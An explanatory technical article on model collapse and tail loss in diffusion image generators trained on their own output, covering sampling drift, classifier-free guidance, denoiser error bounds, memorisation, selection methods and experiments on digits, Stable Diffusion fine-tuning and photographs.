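# AI-Generated Images in Training Data: Model Collapse in Diffusion Models and How Generated Images Are Filtered Out

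## What are model collapse and tail loss in an image generator?

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. The best-known generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, are diffusion models. Their training pictures come mostly from the web, which now holds many pictures made by earlier generators. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found output from four older generative systems, including DALL-E, in LAION-5B, the public image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, so new models already train, to some extent, on the output of older ones.

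Model collapse occurs when a generative model gets worse over successive rounds of training on generated data. Tail loss is a form of collapse in which the model produces rare cases less often or stops producing them. In the original account of model collapse, tail loss happens first.

### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Training starts from a real picture and random noise. The training software mixes the two, lightly in some examples and almost completely in others. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, give the standard recipe, which amounts to

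xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises. The picture is almost intact at the first steps and looks like static by the last. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise. This is equivalent to estimating the score, which is the direction in which to change the pixels to make the picture more probable. Training adjusts the network to reduce its squared error, averaged over all the training pictures and noise levels.

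To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates which part of it to remove, the software removes a little, and the cycle repeats until a clean picture is left. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt, which steers the result. Most systems add guidance, a sampling setting that pushes each step further towards the prompt but reduces the variety of the images.

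### The training distribution and its tail

A training distribution is what appears in the training data and how often. Suppose a set of one million dog photographs has 80,000 of Labradors and 100 of otterhounds, a rare British breed. The Labradors are in the bulk of the distribution, and the otterhounds, at one picture in 10,000, are in its tail. The tail also includes other scarce breeds and odd combinations, such as an otterhound on a surfboard. In a broader image set, it would include minor painting styles and regional buildings.

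Rare subjects can together make up a noticeable share of a dataset. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that many natural datasets follow a power law, in which the item ranked i appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^β. If β is 1.5, the hundredth most common subject appears a thousandth as often as the most common one, but the subjects ranked below it together account for nearly 8% of the collection.

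Dohmatob and colleagues distinguish a tail that is cut, where nothing beyond a certain rank appears, from one that narrows, where rare things still appear but less often than they should. A subtler kind of damage changes the rare things themselves, and counting them would miss its early stages. In Cosmos magazine's *Degenerative AI*, the computer scientist Ilia Shumailov gives the example of ten blue-eyed dogs among ninety yellow-eyed ones. After one round of training there are still ten, but their eyes are slightly green, and over further rounds the blue disappears.

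### The self-consuming loop

In a self-consuming loop, a model trains on real images, its output is added to the training set for a new model, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle of training and generating is a round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the data in each round as a mixture in which a share λ is generated and the remaining 1 − λ is real.

Alemohammad and colleagues describe three versions of the loop: one uses only generated images, one adds generated images to a fixed real set, and one brings in fresh real images every round. Later authors also distinguish replacement, where each round's generated images replace the old data, from accumulation, where they are added to it. The table shows how these choices affect the real data, assuming that every round generates as many images as the original real set held.

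| Loop design | Training set in round t | Real fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement (generated images only) | Output of the previous round | Zero from round 2 |
| Fixed real set, latest output added | Original real images and the previous round's output | One half |
| Accumulation | Original real images and all output so far | 1/t |
| Accumulation with subsampling | A fixed-size random draw from the accumulated pool | About 1/t |
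| Fresh real data | New real images and earlier output | Set by the experimenter |

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that a model's average error grows without limit when generated data replaces earlier training data, but stays bounded when it accumulates alongside that data, even though the fraction of real data approaches zero in both cases. It also argues that replacement is unrealistic, because training a model doesn't remove earlier data from the internet. This objection applies to much of the early work, which used replacement because it is simple and shows the worst case.

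### Where the idea came from

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named the effect "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion*, a preprint from May 2023. They had first called it "model dementia" but changed the name after readers objected. The new name alludes to mode collapse, a fault in which a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator, can keep producing the same few outputs. Alemohammad and colleagues posted their own preprint, on image models, that July. Nature published a revised version of Shumailov's paper in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, and the term spread from there.

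The Nature paper's experiments include no diffusion model, although its abstract opens with Stable Diffusion. The team tested two simple kinds of generative model (Gaussian mixtures and variational autoencoders) and OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. In each round, the current model was given every block of 64 tokens (word fragments) in the training set and generated the next 64, and these continuations became the next round's training text. The team scored each model by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When no real text was kept, later rounds were 20 to 28 points worse. When a random 10% of the real text was mixed back in each round, the models got only slightly worse. In one example, the ninth-round model continued a prompt about medieval church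 towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues split model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the data distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance. Their simplest illustration is a series of histograms, each built from M draws from the one before. An item with a probability below 1/M appears less than once per round on average, so it soon drops out, and if the resampling continues forever, a single item remains.

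Early collapse, the loss of rare items, happens much sooner than late collapse, when nearly all variety is gone. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved that a histogram repeatedly refitted to its own samples forgets an item in a time roughly proportional to how often the item occurred in the original data. An item with ten examples therefore disappears about ten times sooner than one with a hundred. Total collapse takes a number of rounds proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy (a measure of its variety). Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that, with web-scale data, one could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse begin. If the histogram result carries over to image generators, early collapse is the more pressing concern.

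### The dispute over the word

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse in use, often unstated. In plain words, a model has collapsed when:

- its average error on real data jumps sharply;
- its average error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone;
- its average error grows without limit over the rounds;
- the variance of its output shrinks towards zero;
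- extra training data stops helping at the usual rate;
- whole clusters of real data vanish or blur into one another;
- rare cases disappear;
- it produces things that nothing in the real data supports.

The same experiment can count as model collapse under one definition but not another. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a GAN on face photographs in a loop that kept the real photographs in the training set. Its error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

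The meaning of collapse can also shift within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues define it in terms of lost tails, then prove a theorem about repeatedly fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous one. The curve narrows to a point, and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that all of this growth comes from the curve's centre drifting at random, not from the narrowing. The theorem is therefore not a result about how much damage tail loss does, though a reader could easily take it for one.

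Researchers have still not agreed on a definition of model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes one based on what will almost certainly happen in a single chain of models, because a developer runs one chain and never sees the average of many. *Context Collapse* (2026) counts at least eight definitions and adopts two, error that grows without limit and variance that shrinks toward zero. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating collapse in diffusion models, so that quality levels off somewhere below that of the first model, and preventing it.

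From here on, "model collapse" means any worsening over rounds of training on generated data, and the narrower meaning is spelled out wherever an author's claim depends on it. "Tail loss" means that rare cases disappear or become rarer. It needs its own term because Schaeffer and colleagues, the best-known sceptics about collapse, expect average error to stay under control in practice but still forecast that models will lose real tail data. They say nobody knows how much or how fast.

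### How researchers score a model, and what the scores miss

The usual score for image models is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. Researchers pass a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network that turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its content. They reduce each set to a mean m and a covariance C (how the numbers vary together) and compute

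FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2√(C₁C₂))

A lower FID is better. FID is the same distance as in the bell-curve theorem, so it adds together the drift of the centre and the change in spread, and a single score does not show which of them changed.

Precision and recall measure quality and variety separately. In the same space of numbers, the software draws a sphere around each real picture that reaches to one of its nearest neighbours. Precision is the fraction of generated pictures that fall inside any of these spheres. Recall is the fraction of real pictures that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated ones. A simpler measure of variety, the pairwise diversity score, is the average distance between two generated pictures chosen at random.

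Suppose the dog model stops producing otterhounds, which made up one picture in 10,000, and changes in no other way. If they lay at a distance d from the other dogs, the mean moves by d/10,000, so the first term of FID, which is the square of that shift, is d²/100,000,000. The covariance term moves about as little, unless otterhounds vary in some direction in which no other dog does. Recall falls by at most 0.0001. The pairwise score hardly changes, because only two pairs in 10,000 included an otterhound. All of these differences would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between batches of samples. FID could even improve while the model lost the breed, if its Labradors got a little better at the same time.

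Pairwise scores can also miss clustering. When Shi and colleagues ran a replacement loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the generated pictures formed many tight clusters while their overall range stayed about the same. Two pictures drawn at random will usually come from different clusters, so the average distance between pairs stays high. Shi and colleagues detected the clustering by measuring the distance from each picture to its nearest neighbour.

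Tail risk, the error computed only on rare cases, would show the loss of the otterhounds even if the overall average stayed the same. Measuring it takes a test set with enough rare images, so researchers have to decide in advance which rare subjects to look for. A random sample of 50,000 photographs from the invented collection would contain only about five otterhounds. The proofs that accumulating data keeps a model's error bounded don't address tail risk either, because they concern the average over all real data. In March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work linking any other measure of collapse, including tail loss, to how a training loop handles its old data.

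## Why would training on generated images make a diffusion model lose rare cases?

Researchers have proposed four causes. A rare subject can drop out by chance, because every batch of generated images is finite. Guidance can push it out by favouring the images that best fit the prompt. The network's errors can smear it, and a model that starts copying its training images produces little else. Researchers have proved the chance effect and one form of smearing in idealised models. Experiments show that guidance reduces variety and that small models drift into copying, but how much these two effects harm rare subjects is still mostly conjecture.

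### Sampling accidents

A model can learn the exact frequency of a rare case and still, by chance, generate no examples of it for the next model's training set. In the dog collection, one picture in 10,000 shows an otterhound. If a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 20,000 images to train its successor, two of them will show otterhounds on average. But each image has a 0.9999 chance of showing something else, so the chance that none shows an otterhound is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%.

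If the generated images include no otterhounds, and the next model trains only on those images and reproduces their frequencies, the breed cannot reappear in any later round. If some otterhounds remain, the next round repeats the same random draw, starting from however many there are. The chance that the breed has disappeared is about 28% after two rounds and 54% after five.

Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift. Genes are resampled in the same way as the data in the histograms of Shumailov and colleagues. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon et al., 2024) compares this drift to what happens when a diffusion model is repeatedly fine-tuned on its own output. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) extends the comparison to text and adds that a rare form's expected share stays the same from one round to the next, while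 only the random variation around it builds up. Averaged over many runs, otterhounds would stay at one in 10,000 even after most of the runs had lost them.

A larger dataset is less likely to lose a rare subject by chance. If the model had generated 10 million images, about a thousand would show otterhounds, and the chance of losing them all would be negligible. A web-scale training set should therefore lose by chance only subjects that appear in it a handful of times, while a fine-tuning set of a few thousand pictures is far more likely to lose subjects this way. Adding new real photographs can also bring a lost subject back. A batch of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one otterhound.

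The arithmetic assumes a model that copies frequencies exactly, and real networks don't. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained models with pure drift and finds an additional measurable bias. Its two small sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen. They lost variants more slowly than drift predicts, but they also kept spurious ones. The rule that a vanished subject cannot return therefore holds strictly only for a model that copies exactly. A neural network might still produce something like an otterhound after the last one had disappeared from its training data, but nothing in that data would favour a correct otterhound over a wrong one.

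In other cases the bias makes things worse. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, used a mix of 80% T-shirts and 20% bags from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. They trained a small generator by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, on 128 images per round. They called a bag typical if a classifier scored it at least as bag-like as the median real bag, and they counted a run as a failure if the share of typical bags had fallen by more than half after six rounds.

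With 8 fresh real images and 120 generated ones in each round, 42% of the runs failed, compared with the 22% expected if each model simply copied the proportions in its training set. With 72 fresh real images, 9% failed and 4% were expected to. Chance alone therefore accounts for about half of the failures, and the rest must come from how the model learns. However, a class that makes up a fifth of 128 images is not really rare, so the ratio may not hold for large collections.

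### Guidance

Chance leaves a rare subject's share unchanged on average, but sampling settings that favour likely outcomes push it steadily down. Suppose that a prompt has two variants, and the model produces one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Before sampling, raise both probabilities to the power 1.5 and rescale them so that they add up to 1. The rarer variant now has

0.1^1.5 / (0.1^1.5 + 0.9^1.5) = 0.0316 / (0.0316 + 0.8538) ≈ 3.6%

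If the next model learns these proportions exactly and its developer sharpens them in the same way, the rarer variant drops to 0.7%, and a third round leaves 0.06%. Each round raises the odds against the variant to the power 1.5, so they grow from 9:1 to 27:1, then 140:1, then about 1,660:1. Generating more images would reduce the risk of losing the variant by chance, but it wouldn't stop this decline, because sharpening lowers the variant's probability.

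*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models, whose users sharpen the output whenever they set the temperature, a randomness control, below 1. Repeated sharpening concentrates all the probability on the most likely option. To separate this effect from chance, the researchers repeatedly trained a small language model on an accumulating mix of real text and its own output. Its error on held-out text grew about 90 times faster at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1, where there is no sharpening and only chance can remove rare items. This is good evidence that sharpening is a separate cause and that keeping the old data does not necessarily stop it, but the experiment used text, not images.

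Image generators do not sharpen in quite this way. Ho and Salimans introduced the usual method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). At every step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once without any prompt (∅), and the software extrapolates from the second estimate through the first:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + γ · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

The guidance strength γ is 1 when there is no guidance and larger when there is some. As *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) sets out, the formula corresponds to a target distribution proportional to

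p(x|c) · [p(x|c) / p(x)]^(γ−1)

The ratio in brackets is how many times more likely the image x is with the prompt than without it. Guidance therefore lowers the share of images only loosely connected to the prompt, and rare images are not necessarily among them. If the two variants in the worked example are equally common across all images, the target reduces to plain sharpening, and γ = 1.5 gives the 3.6% above. If the rarer variant is also nine times rarer without the prompt, the two ratios are equal and its share stays at 10%.

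Which case applies can depend on the captions. Suppose people write "dog" under half of their Labrador pictures but only a fifth of their otterhound pictures, because otterhound owners tend to name the breed. For the prompt "dog", the target's ratio of otterhounds to Labradors is 37% lower at γ = 1.5 than without guidance, and nearly 400 times lower at γ = 7.5. Under this formula, guidance makes rare subjects rarer when people describe them differently from common ones, which seems likely for many rare subjects.

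Guided sampling does not reach this target, however. The software combines two distributions that already contain noise, which gives a different result from combining the clean distributions and then adding noise. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reviews the proofs, including one by Bradley and Nakkiran from 2024 that two common samplers, given the same guidance, produce two different distributions, neither of which is the target. Chidambaram and colleagues studied the same mismatch in *What does guidance do?* (2024). According to *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025), the standard formula lacks a term that would push samples away from one another. Guidance can therefore reduce variety more than the target distribution suggests.

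*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses how guidance loses rare variants when a prompt's images form several clusters. Early in sampling, guidance biases where the paths start out, so fewer of them head towards the weaker clusters, which hold the rarer variants. In the middle, the paths settle into clusters, mostly the strong ones. Late in sampling, guidance pulls the images inside each cluster closer together, so they vary less. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) also uses the common description that guidance sharpens the distribution around its dominant clusters. That is usually the result, but the example of a prompt with several clusters simplifies the process behind it.

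Shi and colleagues ran a loop on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that even modest guidance soon made the images of each digit nearly identical. These images were still clearer than those from an unguided loop, and their FID at the eighth round was slightly better (66.2 against 74.4). A developer who checked only FID would therefore have preferred the guided loop, despite its lower variety within each digit.

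### Errors in the learned denoiser

Even with unlimited images and no guidance, the network's estimate of the noise is slightly wrong, and its mistakes end up in the next training set. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, work out how such mistakes add up. They use these quantities:

- p_data is the distribution of real images.
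- α is the fraction of each training set that consists of fresh real images, so 1 − α is the generated share.
- p̂ᵢ is the distribution of the images that the model produces in round i.
- qᵢ = α·p_data + (1 − α)·p̂ᵢ is the mixture on which the next model trains.
- εᵢ² is the score error. At each moment of the denoising process, take the squared gap between the network's direction and the correct direction for qᵢ, then add up these gaps over the whole process and average over many images.
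- ηᵢ, the observability, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the portion of this error that leaves a trace in the finished image.

They measure the distance between two distributions by the χ² divergence: χ²(p‖q) is the average of (p/q − 1)² over images from q. The damage done in one round is Iᵢ = χ²(p̂ᵢ₊₁‖qᵢ), and the total drift from real images is Dᵢ = χ²(p̂ᵢ‖p_data). Their main result bounds the damage in one round on both sides:

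¼·ηᵢ·εᵢ² − C·εᵢ⁴ ≤ Iᵢ ≤ 4·εᵢ² + c·εᵢ⁴

C and c are constants. The bound holds when the score error is small. The fourth-power terms then hardly matter, so the damage is proportional to εᵢ² to within a constant factor. The upper bound follows a well-known argument. The lower bound is new, as far as the three researchers know, even for diffusion models outside a retraining loop. It means that an error that is detectable in the output must do some harm.

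Fresh real images then dilute the drift. Since qᵢ/p_data − 1 equals (1 − α)·(p̂ᵢ/p_data − 1), squaring gives χ²(qᵢ‖p_data) = (1 − α)²·Dᵢ. If half of the training images are real, only a quarter of the drift carries over into the next training set. Combining the new damage with the diluted old drift gives an approximate law for the total after N rounds:

D_N + C_bias ≍ Σ (1 − α)^(2(N−1−k)) · εₖ², summed over rounds k = 0 to N − 1

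The sign ≍ means "equal up to constant factors". An error from m rounds ago counts for (1 − α)^(2m) of its original size, where α is the share of fresh data. With 10% fresh data, an error still counts for 12% after ten rounds, whereas with 50% it falls to 1.6% after three.

The law holds only if the errors over all rounds add up to a finite total, so later models must become more and more accurate. The additive constant C_bias is also at least as large as the proof's upper limit on the drift, so the law alone does not guarantee a large drift when the sum is large. A separate result covers the case where the score error never falls below some floor, which seems closer to practice. In that case, the drift keeps returning to at least a level proportional to the floor.

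None of this is specific to rare cases. Suppose a model stops producing a group of subjects that makes up a fraction m of real images, and gets the relative frequencies of everything else right. The drift is then m/(1 − m), or about 0.0001 for the otterhounds. A model with a drift of 0.01 could have lost everything in the rarest 1% of its data. Errors might concentrate in rare cases because training minimises the average error over all pictures, and mistakes on one picture in 10,000 barely affect that average. But this is a conjecture, and the theorem doesn't include it.

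The test of the theory has the same gap. Khelifa and colleagues ran 20 rounds on an artificial ten-dimensional distribution of five well-separated Gaussian clusters, with 100,000 points per round and ten runs per setting. Each cluster held a fifth of the probability, so none was rare. With 10% fresh data the clusters gradually spread out and blurred, with 50% they blurred moderately, and with 90% the distribution stayed stable. To see how long errors last, they replaced one round's score with an accurate one and measured how much the final drift fell. With 10% fresh data, errors from more than ten rounds earlier still affected the final drift, while with 90% only errors from the latest round did, as the law predicts.

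No cluster in this test was rare, so the test could not have shown the loss of rare cases. It used a kernel density estimator instead of a neural network, which in effect puts a Gaussian blob on every training point. The blobs were as wide as the clusters, so a single fit roughly doubles a cluster's variance, and part of the spreading at low α comes from the method itself. The team also trained neural networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the observability settled between 0.25 and 0.35 at every fresh-data share, so about 30% of the score error appeared in the finished images.

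Even a perfect network would not remove the problem entirely. Samplers usually stop at a small noise level t₀, because the score becomes hard to estimate as the last of the noise disappears, so each image keeps a little noise. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that this leftover noise alone moves the training loop away from the real distribution. The loop settles on a blend of progressively noisier copies of the real distribution, in which the copy that has gone through k + 1 rounds has a weight of α(1 − α)^k.

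They also worked out which features suffer most. They split the distribution into components of increasing degree n, where low degrees describe its centre and spread and high degrees describe finer structure such as tails and separate clusters. In the long run, a component keeps this fraction of its original size:

α·e^(−n·t₀/2) / (1 − (1 − α)·e^(−n·t₀/2))

With t₀ = 0.02, as in the five-cluster test, and 10% fresh data, a component of degree 2 keeps 83% of its size and one of degree 20 keeps 31%. With 50% fresh data, the degree-20 component keeps 69%. This is the clearest proof that a diffusion loop damages the tail more than the bulk. The size of the effect in practice is less clear. Generated images lost fine detail over eight rounds on CIFAR-10, but the researchers attribute this to smoothing by the trained network, because leftover noise adds fine-grained variation to an image.

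The bag experiment shows that smearing can make typical members of a class scarce even when the class keeps its size. In a version with 72 real and 56 generated images per round, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the internal code of each generated image before it went into the next training set. After six rounds the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without the added noise. In every round the noise turned typical bags into marginal ones, but it also turned some T-shirts into images that passed for bags, which kept the number of bags steady. Zhang and colleagues added this noise deliberately, but a sampler that stops early also leaves random noise behind.

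Stopping the sampler early can also help by reducing outliers. Zhang and colleagues ran loops on points in a plane, with a rare cluster holding 5% of the data, and again added noise to the generated points. With a standard DDIM sampler, which adds no fresh randomness while it removes noise, 47% of the points on the rare side were outliers by the sixth round, compared with 12.5% when they stopped the sampler early. A developer who reduced t₀ to avoid smoothing could therefore get more outliers, which also damage the rare cluster.

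### From generating to copying

A diffusion model produces new images when it trains on enough pictures but copies its training images when it trains on very few. Shi and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that a self-consuming loop moves a model from producing new images to copying. They ran a replacement loop on each of six nested subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,024 to 32,768 images, training a new model from scratch in every round. They scored each model by the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image, so a low score indicates copying.

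The score fell almost exponentially over the rounds. With 32,768 starting images, the early models generated pictures that hardly resembled their training data, but after several rounds the models could only copy that data. This took more rounds with larger starting sets. With 1,024 images, the model copied its training data from the first round.

The size of the training set stayed the same throughout each loop, so size alone cannot explain the change. Shi and colleagues looked instead at the entropy of the training images, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. They could not compute it directly, because nobody knows the true probability of an image, so they estimated it from the distances between neighbours:

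entropy ≈ constant + (d/N) · Σ log r(x)

Here N is the number of images, d is the number of dimensions, and r(x) is the distance from image x to its nearest neighbour in the set. Because N and d are fixed, the estimate falls only when images crowd together. It fell in every loop, which shows the clustering that pairwise scores miss. Across all rounds and dataset sizes, the correlation between the entropy of a training set and the logarithm of the model's copying score was 0.91. The variance of the training set was a much weaker predictor of the score.

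This strong correlation doesn't explain why the entropy falls. Shi and colleagues say they have no rigorous answer, but suggest that finite samples, training and sampling errors and the model's biases could all contribute. Those are largely the causes described above, so they may lead to copying, which may then speed them up. A model that copies its training set is close to the idealised copier in the otterhound example. It can no longer fill in a missing subject by generalising, and each round of sampling leaves out some of its training pictures. This resembles what happened in the smallest loops, where image quality barely dropped but duplicates multiplied and parts of the original set disappeared.

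The team did not track named rare subjects, so the experiments do not show which parts of the distribution disappeared. Because the overall range of the images hardly changed, the damage in these runs may have been more a matter of gaps throughout the distribution than a missing tail. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, and the largest starting set was tiny by commercial standards. Larger sets delayed the change, so a model trained on hundreds of millions of images might need many more rounds to reach it, if it ever did.

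Shi and colleagues used the entropy finding to design two ways of choosing training images. Both first use DINOv2, an image-recognition network, to turn each candidate image into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two images reflects their content more than their individual pixels. Greedy Selection starts from a random image, then repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from everything chosen so far, until the set is full. The Threshold Decay Filter adds any image that lies farther than a set distance from all those already chosen. If a full pass adds nothing, the filter shrinks the distance by 5% and tries again. The team introduced this gentler method because Greedy Selection can go too far, making the chosen set more spread out with every round.

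In an accumulation loop that trained on a fixed-size selection each round, FID at the eighth round was 75.7 with random selection and 44.7 with Greedy Selection. On a set of 8,192 face photographs, the greedy method filled 65% of the eighth training set with real pictures, against 12.5% for random selection, without labels showing which pictures were real. Generated pictures sat in tight clusters with real ones between and around them, so the method, which favours isolated images, mostly picked real ones. In the guided loop on handwritten digits, selection cut FID at the eighth round from 66.2 to 22.4.

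How much to discard also matters. In a replacement loop, the team generated twice as many images as they needed and varied how many they kept for training. Keeping all of them gave an FID of 49.5, keeping 80% gave 38.2, and keeping only 20% gave 56.0, because the model then had too little data.

Their most realistic test imitated a developer who updates a model once. A model trained on 32,768 real images had an FID of 28.0. The team pooled those images with 10,000 new real ones and 10,000 generated by the model, then selected 40,000 to train the next model. Random selection raised FID to 30.8 despite the extra real images, whereas entropy-based selection lowered it to 27.5. The entropy-based method ought to favour rare subjects, which tend to lie far from other images, but a badly malformed generated image can be just as isolated, and a rule based on distance alone cannot tell the two apart.

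## What happened when diffusion models were trained repeatedly on generated images?

When researchers trained each new diffusion model only on images generated by the previous one, the images became worse, less varied or both, often within five rounds. They degraded less when new real images were added every round. Most experiments measured average quality and overall variety, which can hide the loss of rare subjects. The most direct test of that loss used chest X-rays, and its results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

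### Quality, variety and guidance

Alemohammad and colleagues ran their loops with a GAN that generated faces and a diffusion model that generated MNIST digits. The diffusion model received a label naming the digit to generate. In the loop without real data, the team trained a model from scratch each round on 60,000 images from the previous round's model. They repeated the loop at several guidance strengths, from γ = 1 (no guidance) to γ = 2.

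Without guidance, precision and recall both fell steadily, and by the tenth round the digits were illegible. On a two-dimensional map of the images, the clusters for the ten digits had drifted away from the real ones and merged. With guidance at just γ = 1.25, the digits still looked real after ten rounds, but recall had fallen to zero and the model produced little more than one version of each digit, a problem that would not be visible to someone inspecting the images one at a time.

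Adding the 60,000 original digits to every training set slowed these declines but did not reverse them. Guidance still protected precision but reduced recall. Keeping the output of every past round, instead of only the latest, slowed the declines further.

Adding new real images stopped the decline, at least as measured by FID. With 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 generated ones in each round, FID levelled off after a few rounds, and it reached the same level whether the first model had started from 2,000 real digits or 3,000. But this test used no guidance, and the team tracked FID instead of precision and recall, so it does not show that fresh images protect variety when guidance is on. The team's simulations with bell curves were less encouraging, because even a slight bias towards typical samples meant that enlarging a mostly generated dataset eventually stopped improving the model.

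Guidance also mattered most in experiments with Stable Diffusion, which is much closer to what people use than a digit generator. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four small collections: 1,008 pictures of Pokémon, 1,000 photographs of celebrities, 832 photographs of butterflies and 391 drawings in a style called Kumapi. Each of the six rounds started with the original Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned it on the latest images and generated one new picture for each caption, so errors could build up only in the images, not in the network.

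At the common guidance setting of 7.5, the pictures began to deteriorate in the third round and were unrecognisable two or three rounds later. The team varied eleven other factors, including the learning rate, the length of training, the number of sampling steps and the wording of the captions, and the images degraded every time. They compared settings by a "collapse rate", the average rise in FID per round:

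collapse rate = (FID₆ − FID₁) / 5

Guidance affected this rate more than anything else and also changed the kind of damage. At γ = 1, the pictures grew blurrier until no structure remained. At 7.5, the colours became saturated and repetitive patterns spread across the image. The best values were about 2.5 for the Pokémon and Kumapi pictures and 1.5 for the photographs. Raising γ to 7.5 made the first round's images slightly better but those from later rounds much worse.

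Shrinking variance, the usual theoretical account of collapse, fits the blurring but not the garish images. The team turned instead to a model from animal breeding. Give each image a trait, here the strength of its fine detail, and let the trait follow a bell curve. In each round only a slice of the images, such as the most detailed ones, shapes the next generation. Cutting out this slice multiplies the variance by a factor c₂ below 1 and shifts the mean by c₁ standard deviations. The next generation inherits part of that shift, and new random variation adds σ_E² to the variance:

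σ²ₜ₊₁ = c₂·σ²ₜ + σ_E²

The variance therefore settles at σ_E²/(1 − c₂), but the mean moves by c₁c₂σ_E/√(1 − c₂) every round. If only the top 5% count, c₁ is about 2.06 and c₂ about 0.14, so the mean climbs by 0.31σ_E per round without limit. A feature's spread can therefore stay constant while its average moves further and further from the average in real images.

The team found that keeping the top 5% matched the measured detail at γ = 7.5, and keeping the lowest 30% matched it at γ = 1. But they chose which part to keep separately for each value of γ, and each curve covers only six rounds, so the match is weak evidence that the model would predict a new case.

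ReDiFine, the proposed remedy, has two parts. During fine-tuning, it hides the caption for a fifth of the training examples, so the network keeps updating both its estimate with a prompt and its estimate without one. Otherwise the gap between the two estimates grows over the rounds, and guidance multiplies that gap. During sampling, the guidance scale γ starts at 7.5 and falls exponentially, which weakens guidance in the late steps that fill in fine detail. Without tuning, ReDiFine's collapse rate came close to the best fixed γ's on all four collections. In a longer run of twelve rounds, it kept its image quality, while a fixed γ of 2.5 eventually failed. Either part alone did better than the combination on Pokémon but worse on the other three collections.

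Recall dropped in all the team's experiments with ordinary fine-tuning. But the experiments could not test whether rare subjects disappear by chance, because every caption produced one picture in every round, so even a rare Pokémon that became badly drawn stayed in the set.

### Why some image sets fall apart faster

Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, ran an experiment much like the one that had produced illegible digits in ten rounds, but their digits were still recognisable after 100. They too trained a new model from scratch each round, on 50,000 generated images (5,000 of each digit), and used no real images after the first round. The digits became repetitive, each converging on a few templates, and FID measured against the original digits levelled off after about 90 rounds. In a version without labels, the digits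 also stayed recognisable, but FID rose almost linearly through all 100 rounds.

Photographs held up much worse. The team made a set called ImageNet-5 by merging categories of the ImageNet photo collection into cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds, with about 10,000 pictures of each. By the fifth round, most of the generated pictures no longer showed a recognisable object, and by the end they were simple textures and blobs of colour.

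Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to compressibility: a few dimensions are enough to describe a handwritten digit, while a photograph of a monkey needs many more. They tracked this with the participation ratio, which counts how many independent directions carry most of the variation in a set of images:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i. PR is k when the variance is spread equally across k directions and 1 when it all lies along one direction. PR fell in both loops.

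Compressibility is a plausible explanation, but two datasets are not enough to establish it, and the training also differed. The digit models trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 256 images, or about 51 million examples. The photo models had the harder task but trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 40, or 12 million examples, less than a quarter as many. Since a diffusion loop's damage grows with the square of the network's error, an undertrained photo model would collapse faster however compressible its data was. The two digit loops used the same data and almost the same number of images per round, yet only one set of digits became unreadable. Differences in the networks and their training probably account for much of that gap.

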